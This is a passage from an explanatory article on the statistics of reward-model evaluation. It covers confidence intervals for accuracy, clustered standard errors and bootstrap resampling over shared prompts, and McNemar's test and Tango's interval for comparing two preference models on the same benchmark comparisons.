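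At n = 100, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was even lower in smaller samples. Basic bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less often than intended. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the intended coverage even in small samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

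The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, including the middling ones where the Wald interval does fairly well. When accuracy on safety is around 95%, the interval's coverage is closer to the 87.7% calculated above.

The simulation favored the Bayesian interval over the Wilson interval because it drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior the Bayesian method assumed. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran tests in which the prior was wrong, for example with true accuracies clustered around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem disappeared fairly quickly as n grew. They also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each, and found much the same pattern.

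Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion for text classifiers, using samples of 10 to 250 and true performance of 50% to 95%. The Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate, and the Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all did better.

The Wilson interval's coverage can also be too low when the sample is very small and accuracy is very high. With three trials and a true success rate of 95%, a single failure is enough to make the interval exclude the true rate, so coverage is 85.7%. With 11 trials at the same rate, it is 89.8%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, adopts the Wilson interval because the Wald interval has zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails, but it overstates the Wilson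 interval's coverage by describing it as near-nominal even with three trials and success rates near 0% or 100%.

Larger samples narrow the range of true accuracies where the Wilson interval has poor coverage, but they don't eliminate it. At any sample size, there is a true accuracy so close to 100% that the interval excludes it whenever the sample contains a miss, and coverage there can fall to about 84%. With 99 comparisons, this happens at a true accuracy of about 99.8%. Brown and colleagues give a small correction for samples with only one to three misses. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage, perhaps because a safety decision depends on the lower limit, can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider.

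### Does it matter in large samples?

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the Wald interval is fine when the sample is large. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use, do no worse in large samples, and spare the evaluator from deciding what counts as large.

The table below compares the two intervals at several sample sizes. A set of 60 might be a small custom test, 157 is the number of harmless safety prompts in RM-Bench, 450 is the number of safety prompts in RewardBench 2, and 1,248 is the size of the ELOQUENT test split. Widths are measured from one end of the interval to the other, in percentage points.

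| n | Accuracy | Wald interval | Width | Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 58.4 to 81.6 | 23.2 | 57.5 to 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 157 | 70% | 62.8 to 77.2 | 14.3 | 62.4 to 76.6 | 14.2 |
| 450 | 70% | 65.8 to 74.2 | 8.5 | 65.6 to 74.1 | 8.4 |
| 1,248 | 70% | 67.5 to 72.5 | 5.1 | 67.4 to 72.5 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 95% | 89.5 to 100.5 | 11.0 | 86.3 to 98.3 | 12.0 |
| 157 | 95% | 91.6 to 98.4 | 6.8 | 90.4 to 97.5 | 7.1 |
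| 450 | 95% | 93.0 to 97.0 | 4.0 | 92.6 to 96.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,248 | 95% | 93.8 to 96.2 | 2.4 | 93.6 to 96.1 | 2.4 |

With 1,248 comparisons, the choice of method hardly matters at either accuracy. With 60 comparisons and an accuracy of 95%, the lower limits differ by more than 3 points. At 70%, the Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the Wald interval, so it isn't simply a more cautious version of it. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) derives the more general result that the main alternatives, apart from Agresti-Coull, are shorter than the Wald interval except near 0% or 100%.

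Whether a sample is large enough for the Wald interval depends more on the number of misses (or hits, if those are rarer) than on n. A model with 99.5% accuracy has only about three misses in 592 comparisons. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of hits and misses are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that even with at least 10 expected misses and a very large n, its coverage can be as low as 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for the Wilson interval. The Wald interval is therefore adequate for a score of 70% on a thousand comparisons, but unreliable for the near-perfect safety scores that many models now get.

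High accuracies have narrower intervals, but this can give a false sense of precision. Someone worried about safety usually cares about the miss rate. At 95% accuracy on 60 prompts, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 1.7% to 13.7%, so the upper limit is about eight times the lower one. On 450 prompts it runs from 3.3% to 7.4%, and the upper limit is still about twice the lower one.

Because ELOQUENT's pairs share prompts, the true uncertainty at n = 1,248 is probably larger than the table suggests.

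### Choosing a prior for a model that is nearly always right

The uniform prior gives a 1% chance that a model's accuracy is above 99%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%. For a strong reward model on an easy safety set, 6.4% may seem more realistic, though neither prior was chosen with reward models in mind.

The difference matters most when the model makes no mistakes. If it gets 99 of 99 right, the lower limit is 96.4% with the uniform prior and 97.5% with the Jeffreys prior. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits are both 96.3%. If it gets 96 right, the lower limits with the two priors are 91.5% and 92.1%, a gap too small to affect most decisions.

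An interval that cuts off 2.5% on each side never reaches 100%, even if the model got everything right, so the uniform-prior interval for 3 of 3 ends at 99.4%. Brown and colleagues set the upper limit of the Jeffreys interval to 100% for a perfect score, and the table of cases above follows their convention. They also propose a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for a perfect score, which reduces the lower limit for 3 of 3 from 46.4% to 29.2%.

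An evaluator could also base the prior on past results. If similar models usually score about 95%, the evaluator could use a Beta(19, 1) prior, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen 19 hits and one miss. After 3 hits in 3 decisive safety comparisons, the interval is 84.6% to 99.9%. This is much narrower than 29% to 100%, almost entirely because of the prior, which gives an interval of 82.4% to 99.9% before any data.

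Such a prior can be legitimate if the past results are relevant, but it is a poor basis for a published score. Readers want to know what the test found, and a new model may be worse than its predecessors in the way the test was meant to detect. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for a similar reason. I think the Wilson interval is the best default for a published per-criterion accuracy, reported with the counts so that readers can apply another method or prior.

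### Narrow intervals and an uncertain ranking

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals on 2,830 pairs of responses in three domains. Each pair answers a question from a different user. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response to satisfy that user's stated needs and the other to avoid satisfying them, and the reward model has to pick the one written to satisfy them. Independence is a much more reasonable assumption here than in ELOQUENT because there is only one question per user.

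Their results for six reward models, in percent with 95% intervals, are:

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 1B | 62.4 (58.9 to 65.8) | 71.0 (68.1 to 73.7) | 68.0 (65.1 to 70.7) |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 61.0 (57.5 to 64.4) | 70.6 (67.7 to 73.3) | 69.4 (66.6 to 72.1) |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 66.7 (63.3 to 70.0) | 67.2 (64.2 to 70.1) | 72.0 (69.2 to 74.6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 48.6 (45.0 to 52.1) | 58.9 (55.8 to 62.0) | 55.9 (52.9 to 58.8) |
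| InternLM2 7B | 66.1 (62.7 to 69.4) | 71.8 (69.0 to 74.5) | 75.2 (72.5 to 77.7) |
| InternLM2 20B | 63.5 (60.0 to 66.8) | 67.6 (64.6 to 70.4) | 67.3 (64.5 to 70.1) |

The intervals extend about 3 points in each direction. Ma and colleagues say this confirms that the rankings are "statistically robust rather than artifacts of random variation".

InternLM2 1.8B is the weakest model in every domain, since its interval lies entirely below all the others. On arts questions, its interval includes 50%, so it may be no better than chance there. The other five models clearly beat chance.

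They don't support the ranking as a whole. Among those five models, all the intervals for arts overlap, and so do all the intervals for lifestyle. The only intervals that don't overlap are in the society domain, where InternLM2 7B's is entirely above those of three others. The order also changes between domains: Skywork 8B is first on arts, fifth on lifestyle and second on society. These changes could reflect real differences between domains, chance, or both. On arts, an interval of 3 points in each direction is much narrower than the 18-point gap between the best and worst models but wider than the 0.6-point gap between the top two.

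Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally good. All six models judged the same pairs, so a direct test of the difference between two models can find a gap even when their intervals overlap. The 95% confidence level applies to each interval, not to the table as a whole, so we should expect about one of the 18 intervals to miss its true value.

The claim of robustness is meant to support another result, that a reward model's rank on the benchmark predicts how useful it is for improving a language model's responses. The rank correlations are 0.26 for picking the best of 16 responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, but they are based on only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding more pairs would make each accuracy estimate more precise but would not lower that threshold.

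Ma and colleagues also apply the 3-point margin to a paraphrasing test. After a language model paraphrased all the responses, average accuracy across the three domains changed by at most 2.1 points, which they describe as well within the intervals. But 3 points is the margin for a single domain. The margin for the average of all three is about 1.8 points, so the largest change falls outside it. Neither margin is right for comparing accuracy before and after paraphrasing on the same pairs, because the uncertainty in that difference depends on how many individual predictions changed.

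A bigger problem is that the accuracies in the paraphrasing experiment don't match those in the table above. Before paraphrasing, Skywork 8B averages 62.0% and InternLM2 20B averages 59.7%, while their domain scores in the table average 68.6% and 66.1%. If both sets of results come from the same pairs, sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 6 points, so something else about the data or the scoring must have changed. A Wilson interval is calculated from the recorded hits and misses, so it would be just as narrow if some of them were wrong.

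## Comparisons that share a prompt, and when to use the bootstrap

The Wilson interval and its alternatives assume that comparisons are independent. Many preference benchmarks violate this assumption by using each prompt in several comparisons. A model that gets one comparison wrong is more likely to get others with the same prompt wrong, so these comparisons contain less information than the same number of independent ones. An evaluator can correct for this with a formula or the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data and recomputing the score.

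### Why results from one prompt go together

Mikhailov and colleagues built about ten ELOQUENT comparisons from each instruction, apparently by pairing up five responses. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a *cluster*. The comparisons in a cluster share a topic, so a preference model with little knowledge of the topic will probably do badly on most of the cluster's truthfulness labels. They also share responses, with each response appearing in four of the ten pairs. For an ordinary reward model, five scores determine all ten predictions, so a model that wrongly ranks the worst response first gets all four of that response's pairs wrong.

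The labels are related too. If one of the five responses is harmful and the other four are fine, four of the ten safety comparisons will be decisive. The three decisive safety comparisons in the development split could therefore all come from a single bad response, in which case getting all three right would be little more evidence of accuracy than getting one right.

For each prompt, RM-Bench pairs each of three versions of the better response with each of three versions of the worse one, giving nine pairs. *Beyond Rubrics* reports the average accuracy over all nine. A reward model's six scores determine its nine predictions, and the same difference in content determines the correct answer for every pair.

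In a summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization. For both benchmarks that unit is the prompt, because choosing the prompt and the models determines the pairs.

### The clustered standard error

Let s be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, let s̄ be the overall accuracy, and let n be the number of comparisons. Miller gives a formula for the *clustered standard error* that is equivalent to

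clustered standard error = (1/n) × sqrt(sum over prompts of D²),

where D is the sum of (s − s̄) over all the comparisons for one prompt. In other words, D is the number of hits on that prompt minus the number one would expect at the overall accuracy. If results are independent, the deviations within a prompt tend to cancel, and the formula gives about the same answer as the ordinary one. If all the results for a prompt agree, the deviations add up, and each prompt counts as a single observation.

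The formula becomes easier to interpret if every prompt has the same number of comparisons, m. Multiplying out D² gives the ordinary variance plus one term for every pair of different comparisons that share a prompt. There are n(m − 1) such terms, counting each pair in both orders. If r is the correlation between two results from the same prompt, each term averages r × p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. The variance of the observed accuracy is therefore

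[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent comparisons that would provide the same precision. With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,248 comparisons in the ELOQUENT test split provide the same precision as about 446 independent ones. The standard error is √2.8, or about 1.67, times what it would be if all 1,248 were independent.

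The table shows the effect of other values of r. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the 81.4% truthfulness accuracy of Andresen and colleagues' BERT classifier on the test split.

| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,248 | ± 2.2 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 861 | ± 2.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 657 | ± 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 446 | ± 3.6 points |
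| 0.3 | 3.7 | 337 | ± 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 227 | ± 5.1 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 125 | ± 6.8 points |

The value 0.2 is an assumption, but Miller's results for Anthropic models on three other tests suggest that it is not extreme. On MGSM, which contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies an r of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, two reading tests with about 16 and three questions per passage, respectively. These ratios correspond only very roughly to r values of 0.5 and 0.1, because cluster sizes vary in both tests. None of the three is a preference benchmark, so they give only a rough idea of the plausible range.

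Because of the design effect, an evaluator also gains much less from adding responses to the same prompts than from adding new prompts. With ten models instead of five, 125 instructions would produce 5,625 pairs. At r = 0.2, these would be equivalent to about 574 independent comparisons, only 29% more than with five models, for four and a half times the labeling work. Adding still more pairs per prompt could never raise the effective sample size above 125/0.2, or 625.

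### Estimating the correlation

An evaluator who has the result of each comparison can estimate r directly. Suppose a test has ten prompts with ten comparisons each, and a model's hits per prompt are 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2. The total is 70 hits out of 100, so the expected number per prompt is 7. The calculation has three steps.

1. Square each prompt's difference from 7 and add up the squares, which gives 54. The clustered standard error is √54/100, or 7.3 points.
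2. Compute the ordinary standard error, sqrt(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The squared ratio of the two is 2.57, which is the design effect.
3. Solve 1 + 9r = 2.57 for r, which gives 0.17.

The 100 comparisons give about as much precision as 39 independent ones. This estimate of r is very imprecise because it comes from only ten prompts. One also has to estimate r separately for each model and criterion, since a model's errors on truthfulness can cluster within certain prompts while its errors on naturalness are scattered across prompts.

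When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, as in RM-Bench, the clustered standard error is even simpler to calculate and doesn't require estimating r. Apart from a small correction for the number of prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the prompt averages (each the mean of nine results in RM-Bench) divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

The correlation r between comparisons that share a prompt isn't always positive. A reward model that picks the more elaborate response whenever the styles differ would get three of those six pairs right and three wrong on every RM-Bench prompt. If the three pairs with matching styles were either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, the average for each prompt would be either 6/9 or 3/9, and r would be exactly zero. If the model always got the matching pairs right, every prompt would have the same average, and the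 clustered standard error would be zero. The benchmark uses the same nine style combinations for every prompt, so differences between them do not make the overall average uncertain. For a real model, r could be well above or below zero, so it is better to check than to assume a value.

For accuracies near 100%, an interval based on the clustered standard error has the same weakness as the Wald interval. A reasonable fix is to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. The BERT classifier's safety accuracy of 90.95% on the test split has a Wilson interval of 89.2% to 92.4% if all 1,248 comparisons are independent. With an effective sample size of 446, the interval is 87.9% to 93.3%.

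### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap replaces formulas with simulation. Ideally one would draw many new sets of prompts from the same population and see how much the score varied. Since that is impossible, the bootstrap treats the test set as a stand-in for the population:

1. Put the prompts in a list, keeping all the comparisons for each prompt together.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, with replacement. Some will appear two or three times, and on average about 37% will not appear at all.
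3. Recompute the complete score from the comparisons belonging to the drawn prompts. A prompt that appears twice counts twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval, and the standard deviation of the scores is an estimate of the standard error.

In the example with ten prompts, this gives an interval of about 55% to 83%, which is wider than the Wilson interval of 60.4% to 78.1% for 70 independent hits out of 100.

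Mistakes are most likely in the second step. A bootstrap accounts for dependence only if it resamples the right unit, which here is the prompt. Drawing individual comparisons instead breaks up the clusters and gives the same standard error of 4.6 points as the ordinary formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a separate function that resamples whole clusters. The library also offers a variant called the BCa interval, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and for changes in the standard error as the true value changes.

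Evaluators commonly use 5,000 or 10,000 resamples. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 5,000 on a set of 200 prompts, keeping all models' generations for a prompt together. More resamples reduce the random noise in the percentiles, but they add no information about the model because they all draw from the same prompts.

For plain accuracy, the bootstrap adds little to the clustered formula. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the score or the sampling scheme is complicated. Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa are complicated because they are ratios, or combinations of ratios, whose denominators change from sample to sample. Deriving a formula for their standard errors takes some calculus, whereas the bootstrap only requires rerunning the scoring function on each resample. The bootstrap is also easier for an average over subsets of different sizes,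 or a score with special rules for ties.

### Where the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap can only reproduce variation that is present in the data. If a preference model gets 3 of 3 decisive safety comparisons right, every possible resample also consists of three correct comparisons. All 10,000 resamples therefore score 100%, and both ends of the bootstrap interval are 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result has a lower end of 29%.

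The problem is less obvious when a model makes a few mistakes. The constant answer "both good" is right on 96 of the 99 safety comparisons in the development split. When we resample individual comparisons, 4.8% of the resamples contain none of the three misses, so the 97.5th percentile is 100% and the bootstrap interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. But the true accuracy can't be 100%, since the answer was wrong three times. The Wilson interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, which excludes 100%.

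The bootstrap is unreliable for balanced accuracy on the same data. Only one safety comparison has the label "A" and two have "B", so about 45% of resamples lack at least one of these labels, and accuracy on a missing label is zero divided by zero. The evaluator can drop these resamples or average over the remaining labels, but averaging this way changes what the score measures. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle misleading context, excludes undefined resamples from the interval for the affected measure. This did not change its two main results, because all 10,000 of their resamples were valid. When nearly half the resamples are undefined, no rule for handling them will make the interval trustworthy.

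The hypothetical classifier with three decisive hits and four false alarms had a balanced accuracy of 98.6%. Dropping the resamples where this score is undefined gives a bootstrap interval from about 97% to just under 100%. The three decisive comparisons determine two thirds of the score but add nothing to its apparent uncertainty, because the classifier gets them right in every resample.

Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations with the F1 score, another measure that combines ratios of counts. In small samples, bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, while Bayesian intervals did much better. The Bayesian method puts a uniform prior on the probabilities of the four kinds of result (true and false positives and negatives), draws many sets of probabilities given the observed counts, and computes the F1 score for each.

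The same idea works for balanced accuracy. With a separate uniform prior on the share of hits for each label, the classifier that scored 98.6% gets an interval of about 57% to 95%. This interval excludes the observed score because the priors strongly influence the result when one label has a single comparison and another has two. It still describes what we know better than an interval of 97% to 100%.

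Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters, even if the score is far from 100%. The bootstrap understates the variance by a factor of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of independent clusters. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) corrects for the same shrinkage when resampling n repeated answers to a question, by multiplying each deviation from the original estimate by sqrt(n/(n − 1)). With ten clusters, this correction widens the interval by only 5%. Using the t distribution to allow for uncertainty in the standard error would add about another 15%.

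*MisleadQA* requires at least 20 distinct clusters before including a model in its analysis. That is a sensible minimum, but 20 clusters don't guarantee good coverage, particularly if most of the misses come from two or three of them. ELOQUENT's 125 instructions are well above this minimum, but its development split may fall below it because the 99 comparisons could come from as few as ten instructions.

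### A Bayesian model for clustered results

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered data to see which intervals could cope with it. Each artificial model had an overall accuracy θ, drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. Each cluster then had its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean θ:

cluster accuracy ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The number d controls how much clusters differ. If d is large, all the cluster accuracies are close to θ and results are almost independent. If d is small, some clusters are very easy and others very hard. Bowyer and colleagues drew d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 1.

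They compared normal-theory, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without an adjustment for clusters, along with Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals that assumed independence. Only the Bayesian interval that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. In small samples, the normal-theory interval still had the wrong coverage with Miller's clustered standard error.

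Their Bayesian method works backwards from the observed results to θ. It is short enough to write in a few lines of code:

1. Draw many pairs of values for θ and d from their priors.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed number of hits in every cluster, using the beta-binomial distribution (a binomial distribution whose success rate varies between clusters). Multiply these probabilities together to get a weight.
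3. Draw from the list of θ values, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With 125 prompts, most pairs from the first step will have negligible weight, so it is wise to draw very many of them and to add logarithms instead of multiplying tiny probabilities.

The simulation was a demanding test for the other methods because most of its datasets were strongly clustered. The correlation within a cluster is r = 1/(1 + d), so an r of 0.2 corresponds to d = 4. The simulation drew d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which gives values below 4 about 98% of the time. Nearly all the datasets were therefore more strongly clustered than the r = 0.2 assumed for ELOQUENT, and the average r was about 0.6. As in the simulation without clusters, the Bayesian method also had the advantage of a prior that matched how the data were generated. It is probably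 still the best choice for a small clustered subset, but an evaluator who expects weaker correlation should choose a prior that gives more weight to larger values of d. With well over a hundred prompts and an accuracy of 50% to 90%, the clustered formula should be adequate.

### Averages over criteria and subsets

Leaderboards often combine per-criterion scores into an average. The right interval for the average depends on whether the criteria share prompts.

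In ELOQUENT, every comparison has all five labels. A model that misinterprets a prompt may mispredict the labels for relevance, truthfulness and overall quality together. When the bootstrap draws a prompt, it must therefore take all five labels for every comparison with that prompt. Drawing prompts separately for each criterion would lose the correlation between the scores, just as drawing comparisons separately loses the correlation within a prompt.

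For example, the BERT classifier's five test accuracies average 55.9%. If we ignore clustering within prompts, the margin of error for that average is ± 1.0 points when the criteria are independent and ± 2.3 points when errors on all five are perfectly correlated. The true margin is probably somewhere in between, and we would need the results of individual comparisons to calculate it.

Those results also make the bootstrap unnecessary in this case. Each comparison can be given a score equal to the share of its five labels that the model predicted correctly. Applying the clustered formula to these scores automatically accounts for the correlation between criteria.

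RewardBench 2 has separate prompts for each domain, so there is no such correlation to preserve. One draws 450 safety prompts from the safety set, 475 factuality prompts from the factuality set, and so on, then computes each domain's accuracy and averages them. If the domains have equal weight, the formula is

standard error of the average = sqrt(sum of squared standard errors)/number of domains.

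*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under limits on output length, draws separately in this way to preserve the number of questions in each combination of subject and difficulty. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* instead draws from all its prompts together, so the share of each benchmark varies between resamples. For a test with fixed subset sizes, this adds variation that rebuilding the test would not produce. Suppose a model gets 95% on one subset of 200 prompts and 55% on another. The standard error of its pooled accuracy is 1.9 points if we draw from each subset separately and 2.2 points if we draw from both together.

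ELOQUENT needs both methods. A bootstrap that matches its sampling design draws 25 instructions from each of the five collections and keeps all of each instruction's comparisons and labels together.

Whatever the structure, the averaging has to happen inside each resample. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this for an average over four benchmarks and six models, using the same draw of questions for all the models. It then takes percentiles of the 10,000 averages. Averaging the endpoints of the separate intervals would be wrong because it assumes that all the scores are too high or too low together.

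An interval for an average also doesn't measure the uncertainty of the individual results in it. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise beliefs, resamples 221 source stories to compute intervals for results averaged over 36 combinations of model and prompt. It warns that these intervals don't establish small differences between individual models or how the models rank.

### Choosing what to resample

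A bootstrap interval includes only the kinds of variation that the evaluator resamples. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers* draws questions and then draws from the 16 recorded answers to each, so its intervals cover variation in both. The models and benchmarks stay fixed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* excludes judge errors and differences between training runs, and states this next to its description of the procedure.

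*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) measures how large the effect of one such omission can be. It compares methods for combining the answers of several language models, and some of these methods must first be fitted to data. One method scored 0.6 points higher than another, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.2 when only the test questions were resampled. When each resample also included refitting both methods on new training data, the interval was −0.6 to 2.0. Across all the comparisons, including this step made the intervals about 70% to 180% wider.

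Resampling prompts is appropriate when the reward model is already trained and will be used as it is. To claim that one way of training a preference classifier works better than another, the evaluator would have to train several classifiers with each method.

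## Testing whether one preference model beats another on the same comparisons

Two separate confidence intervals are a poor way to judge which of two models is better. Benchmarks usually give every model the same comparisons, and a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. This shared difficulty lowers both scores, so it mostly cancels out of the difference between them. An evaluator can account for this only by looking at the two models' results comparison by comparison.

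### The comparisons on which two models differ

Every comparison falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the models got it right:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | a | b |
| Model 1 wrong | c | d |

The four counts add up to n. Model 1's accuracy is (a + b)/n and model 2's is (a + c)/n, so the gap between them is (b − c)/n. The comparisons that both models got right cancel out, and those that both got wrong add nothing to either numerator. The gap therefore comes entirely from the b + c *discordant comparisons*, which exactly one model gets right.

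The uncertainty of the gap also depends on the discordant comparisons. Score each comparison 1 if only model 1 is right, −1 if only model 2 is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap. Their squares are 1 on discordant comparisons and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is (b + c)/n, and the variance of a single score is

(b + c)/n − [(b − c)/n]².

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

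standard error of the gap = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose two reward models get 414 and 405 of 450 safety prompts right, a gap of 2 points. If the discordant comparisons, those that only one model gets right, split 12 to 3 in favor of the first model, the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points. If they split 36 to 27, it is 1.8 points. The same gap is therefore more than two standard errors in the first case and barely more than one in the second.

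### McNemar's test

If two models are equally accurate, a discordant comparison is as likely to favor one as the other. Testing for a difference therefore amounts to asking whether a fair coin would plausibly land heads b times in b + c tosses. This is *McNemar's test*, and it comes in three common forms:

- The **exact** form uses the binomial distribution. Its two-sided p-value is twice the probability of min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses (or 1, if that is smaller).
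- The **mid-p** form subtracts the probability of exactly min(b, c) heads from the exact p-value.
- The **chi-square** form computes (b − c)²/(b + c), which is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. A cautious variant replaces b − c with |b − c| − 1, which brings the p-value close to the exact one.

The exact and mid-p tests differ when there are few discordant comparisons. With 11 of them, the exact test rejects equality only for splits of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0. Two equally good models would produce such a split 1.2% of the time, far below the intended 5%. The mid-p test also rejects at 9 to 2, which raises the false alarm rate to 6.5%. Since the number of discordant comparisons varies from sample to sample, these deviations from 5% partly average out. Averaged over every total from 5 to 15, the false alarm rate is 2.1% for the exact test and 4.2% for mid-p. The exact test's false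 alarm rate never exceeds 5%, but the test misses more real differences than mid-p does.

McNemar's test also works for one model graded against two sets of labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had language models choose the dictionary sense of a word in context, then had lexicographers correct some of the labels. The corrections changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The continuity-corrected chi-square statistic is 173.6, so the imbalance is clearly not due to chance. The test does not use the other 4,666 items, on which the grade stayed the same.

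### An interval for the gap

A confidence interval shows how large the gap might be, which a p-value does not. The simplest interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single accuracy. If the models never disagree, its width is zero.

*Tango's interval* applies the idea behind the Wilson interval to paired data. It contains every candidate gap δ for which the observed result would be unsurprising:

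|b − c − nδ| ≤ 1.96 × sqrt(n × (2q + δ − δ²)).

Here q is the best estimate of the share of comparisons that only model 2 gets right, if the true gap is δ:

q = [sqrt(B² + 8ncδ(1 − δ)) − B]/(4n), where B = (2n − b + c)δ − b − c.

A short program can try many values of δ and report the lowest and highest that meet the condition. For δ = 0, the condition reduces to the chi-square form of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant. *Newcombe's interval* avoids the search by combining the two models' Wilson intervals and adjusting for the correlation between their results.

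### A fine-tuned judge and its baseline

Andresen and colleagues tried to improve the Llama judge with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model to favor responses marked as preferred. On the ELOQUENT development split, the fine-tuned judge got 16 of 99 truthfulness labels right, and the original got 9. The Wilson intervals for these accuracies, 10.2% to 24.7% and 4.9% to 16.4%, overlap substantially.

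The net gap is 7 comparisons, but the two totals do not reveal how many comparisons were discordant. The original judge could have been right on anywhere from 0 to 9 comparisons that the fine-tuned judge got wrong. Here are four of the ten possibilities, with the number that only the fine-tuned judge got right first:

| Split | Exact p | Mid-p | Chi-square p | Tango interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
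| 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 3.1 to 13.9 |
| 9 to 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.6 to 14.7 |
| 12 to 5 | 0.14 | 0.096 | 0.090 | −1.2 to 15.9 |
| 16 to 9 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −3.0 to 17.3 |

The improvement is statistically significant in the first row but not in the last two. In the second row, significance depends on the form of the test, which is a good reason to choose the form before seeing the data.

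Both judges are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they probably made many of the same predictions, which makes splits near the top of the table more likely. But all these p-values assume that comparisons are independent, and the 99 comparisons may come from as few as ten instructions. Andresen and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to chance.

Even a significant result would be weak evidence of the judge's ability to recognize truthful responses. The label is "both good" on 85 of the 99 comparisons, so a judge that gave this answer about eight more times could gain seven hits without judging truthfulness any better. And 16 hits is still fewer than the 25 expected from random guessing.

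### What totals can establish without individual predictions

Published totals alone can sometimes answer the question. If model 1 has x₁ hits and model 2 has x₂, where x₁ > x₂, the number of discordant comparisons is at least x₁ − x₂ and at most the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 2n − x₁ − x₂. An evaluator can compute the p-value at both extremes.

For a given net gap x₁ − x₂, the exact p-value is smallest when model 1 wins every discordant comparison, where it equals 2 × (1/2)^(x₁ − x₂). With a net gap of five comparisons, this is 0.0625. A net gap of five or fewer therefore can't be significant at the 5% level in an exact test, however large the test set is.

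This rule covers most of the fine-tuning results. The original and fine-tuned judges differ by a net 4 comparisons on relevance and naturalness and by 1 on safety and overall quality, so none of these differences can be significant. Only the difference on truthfulness could be.

Totals alone can also show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Andresen and colleagues trained another version of the judge with a batch size (the number of examples used for each training update) of 4 instead of 32. It got only 6 truthfulness labels right, 10 fewer than the main version. The exact p-value is between 0.002 and 0.052, depending on how the comparisons on which the two versions disagree are split, and it is below 0.05 for every possible split except 16 to 6. When the batch-size-4 version is compared with the original judge, which got 9 right, the p-value is between 0.25 and 0.61, so there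 is no evidence of a difference.

If the range of p-values includes both significant and nonsignificant results, the only way to tell whether the difference is significant is to get the counts b and c. Those two counts are enough for each pair of models when the comparisons are independent.

### Overlapping intervals and correlated errors

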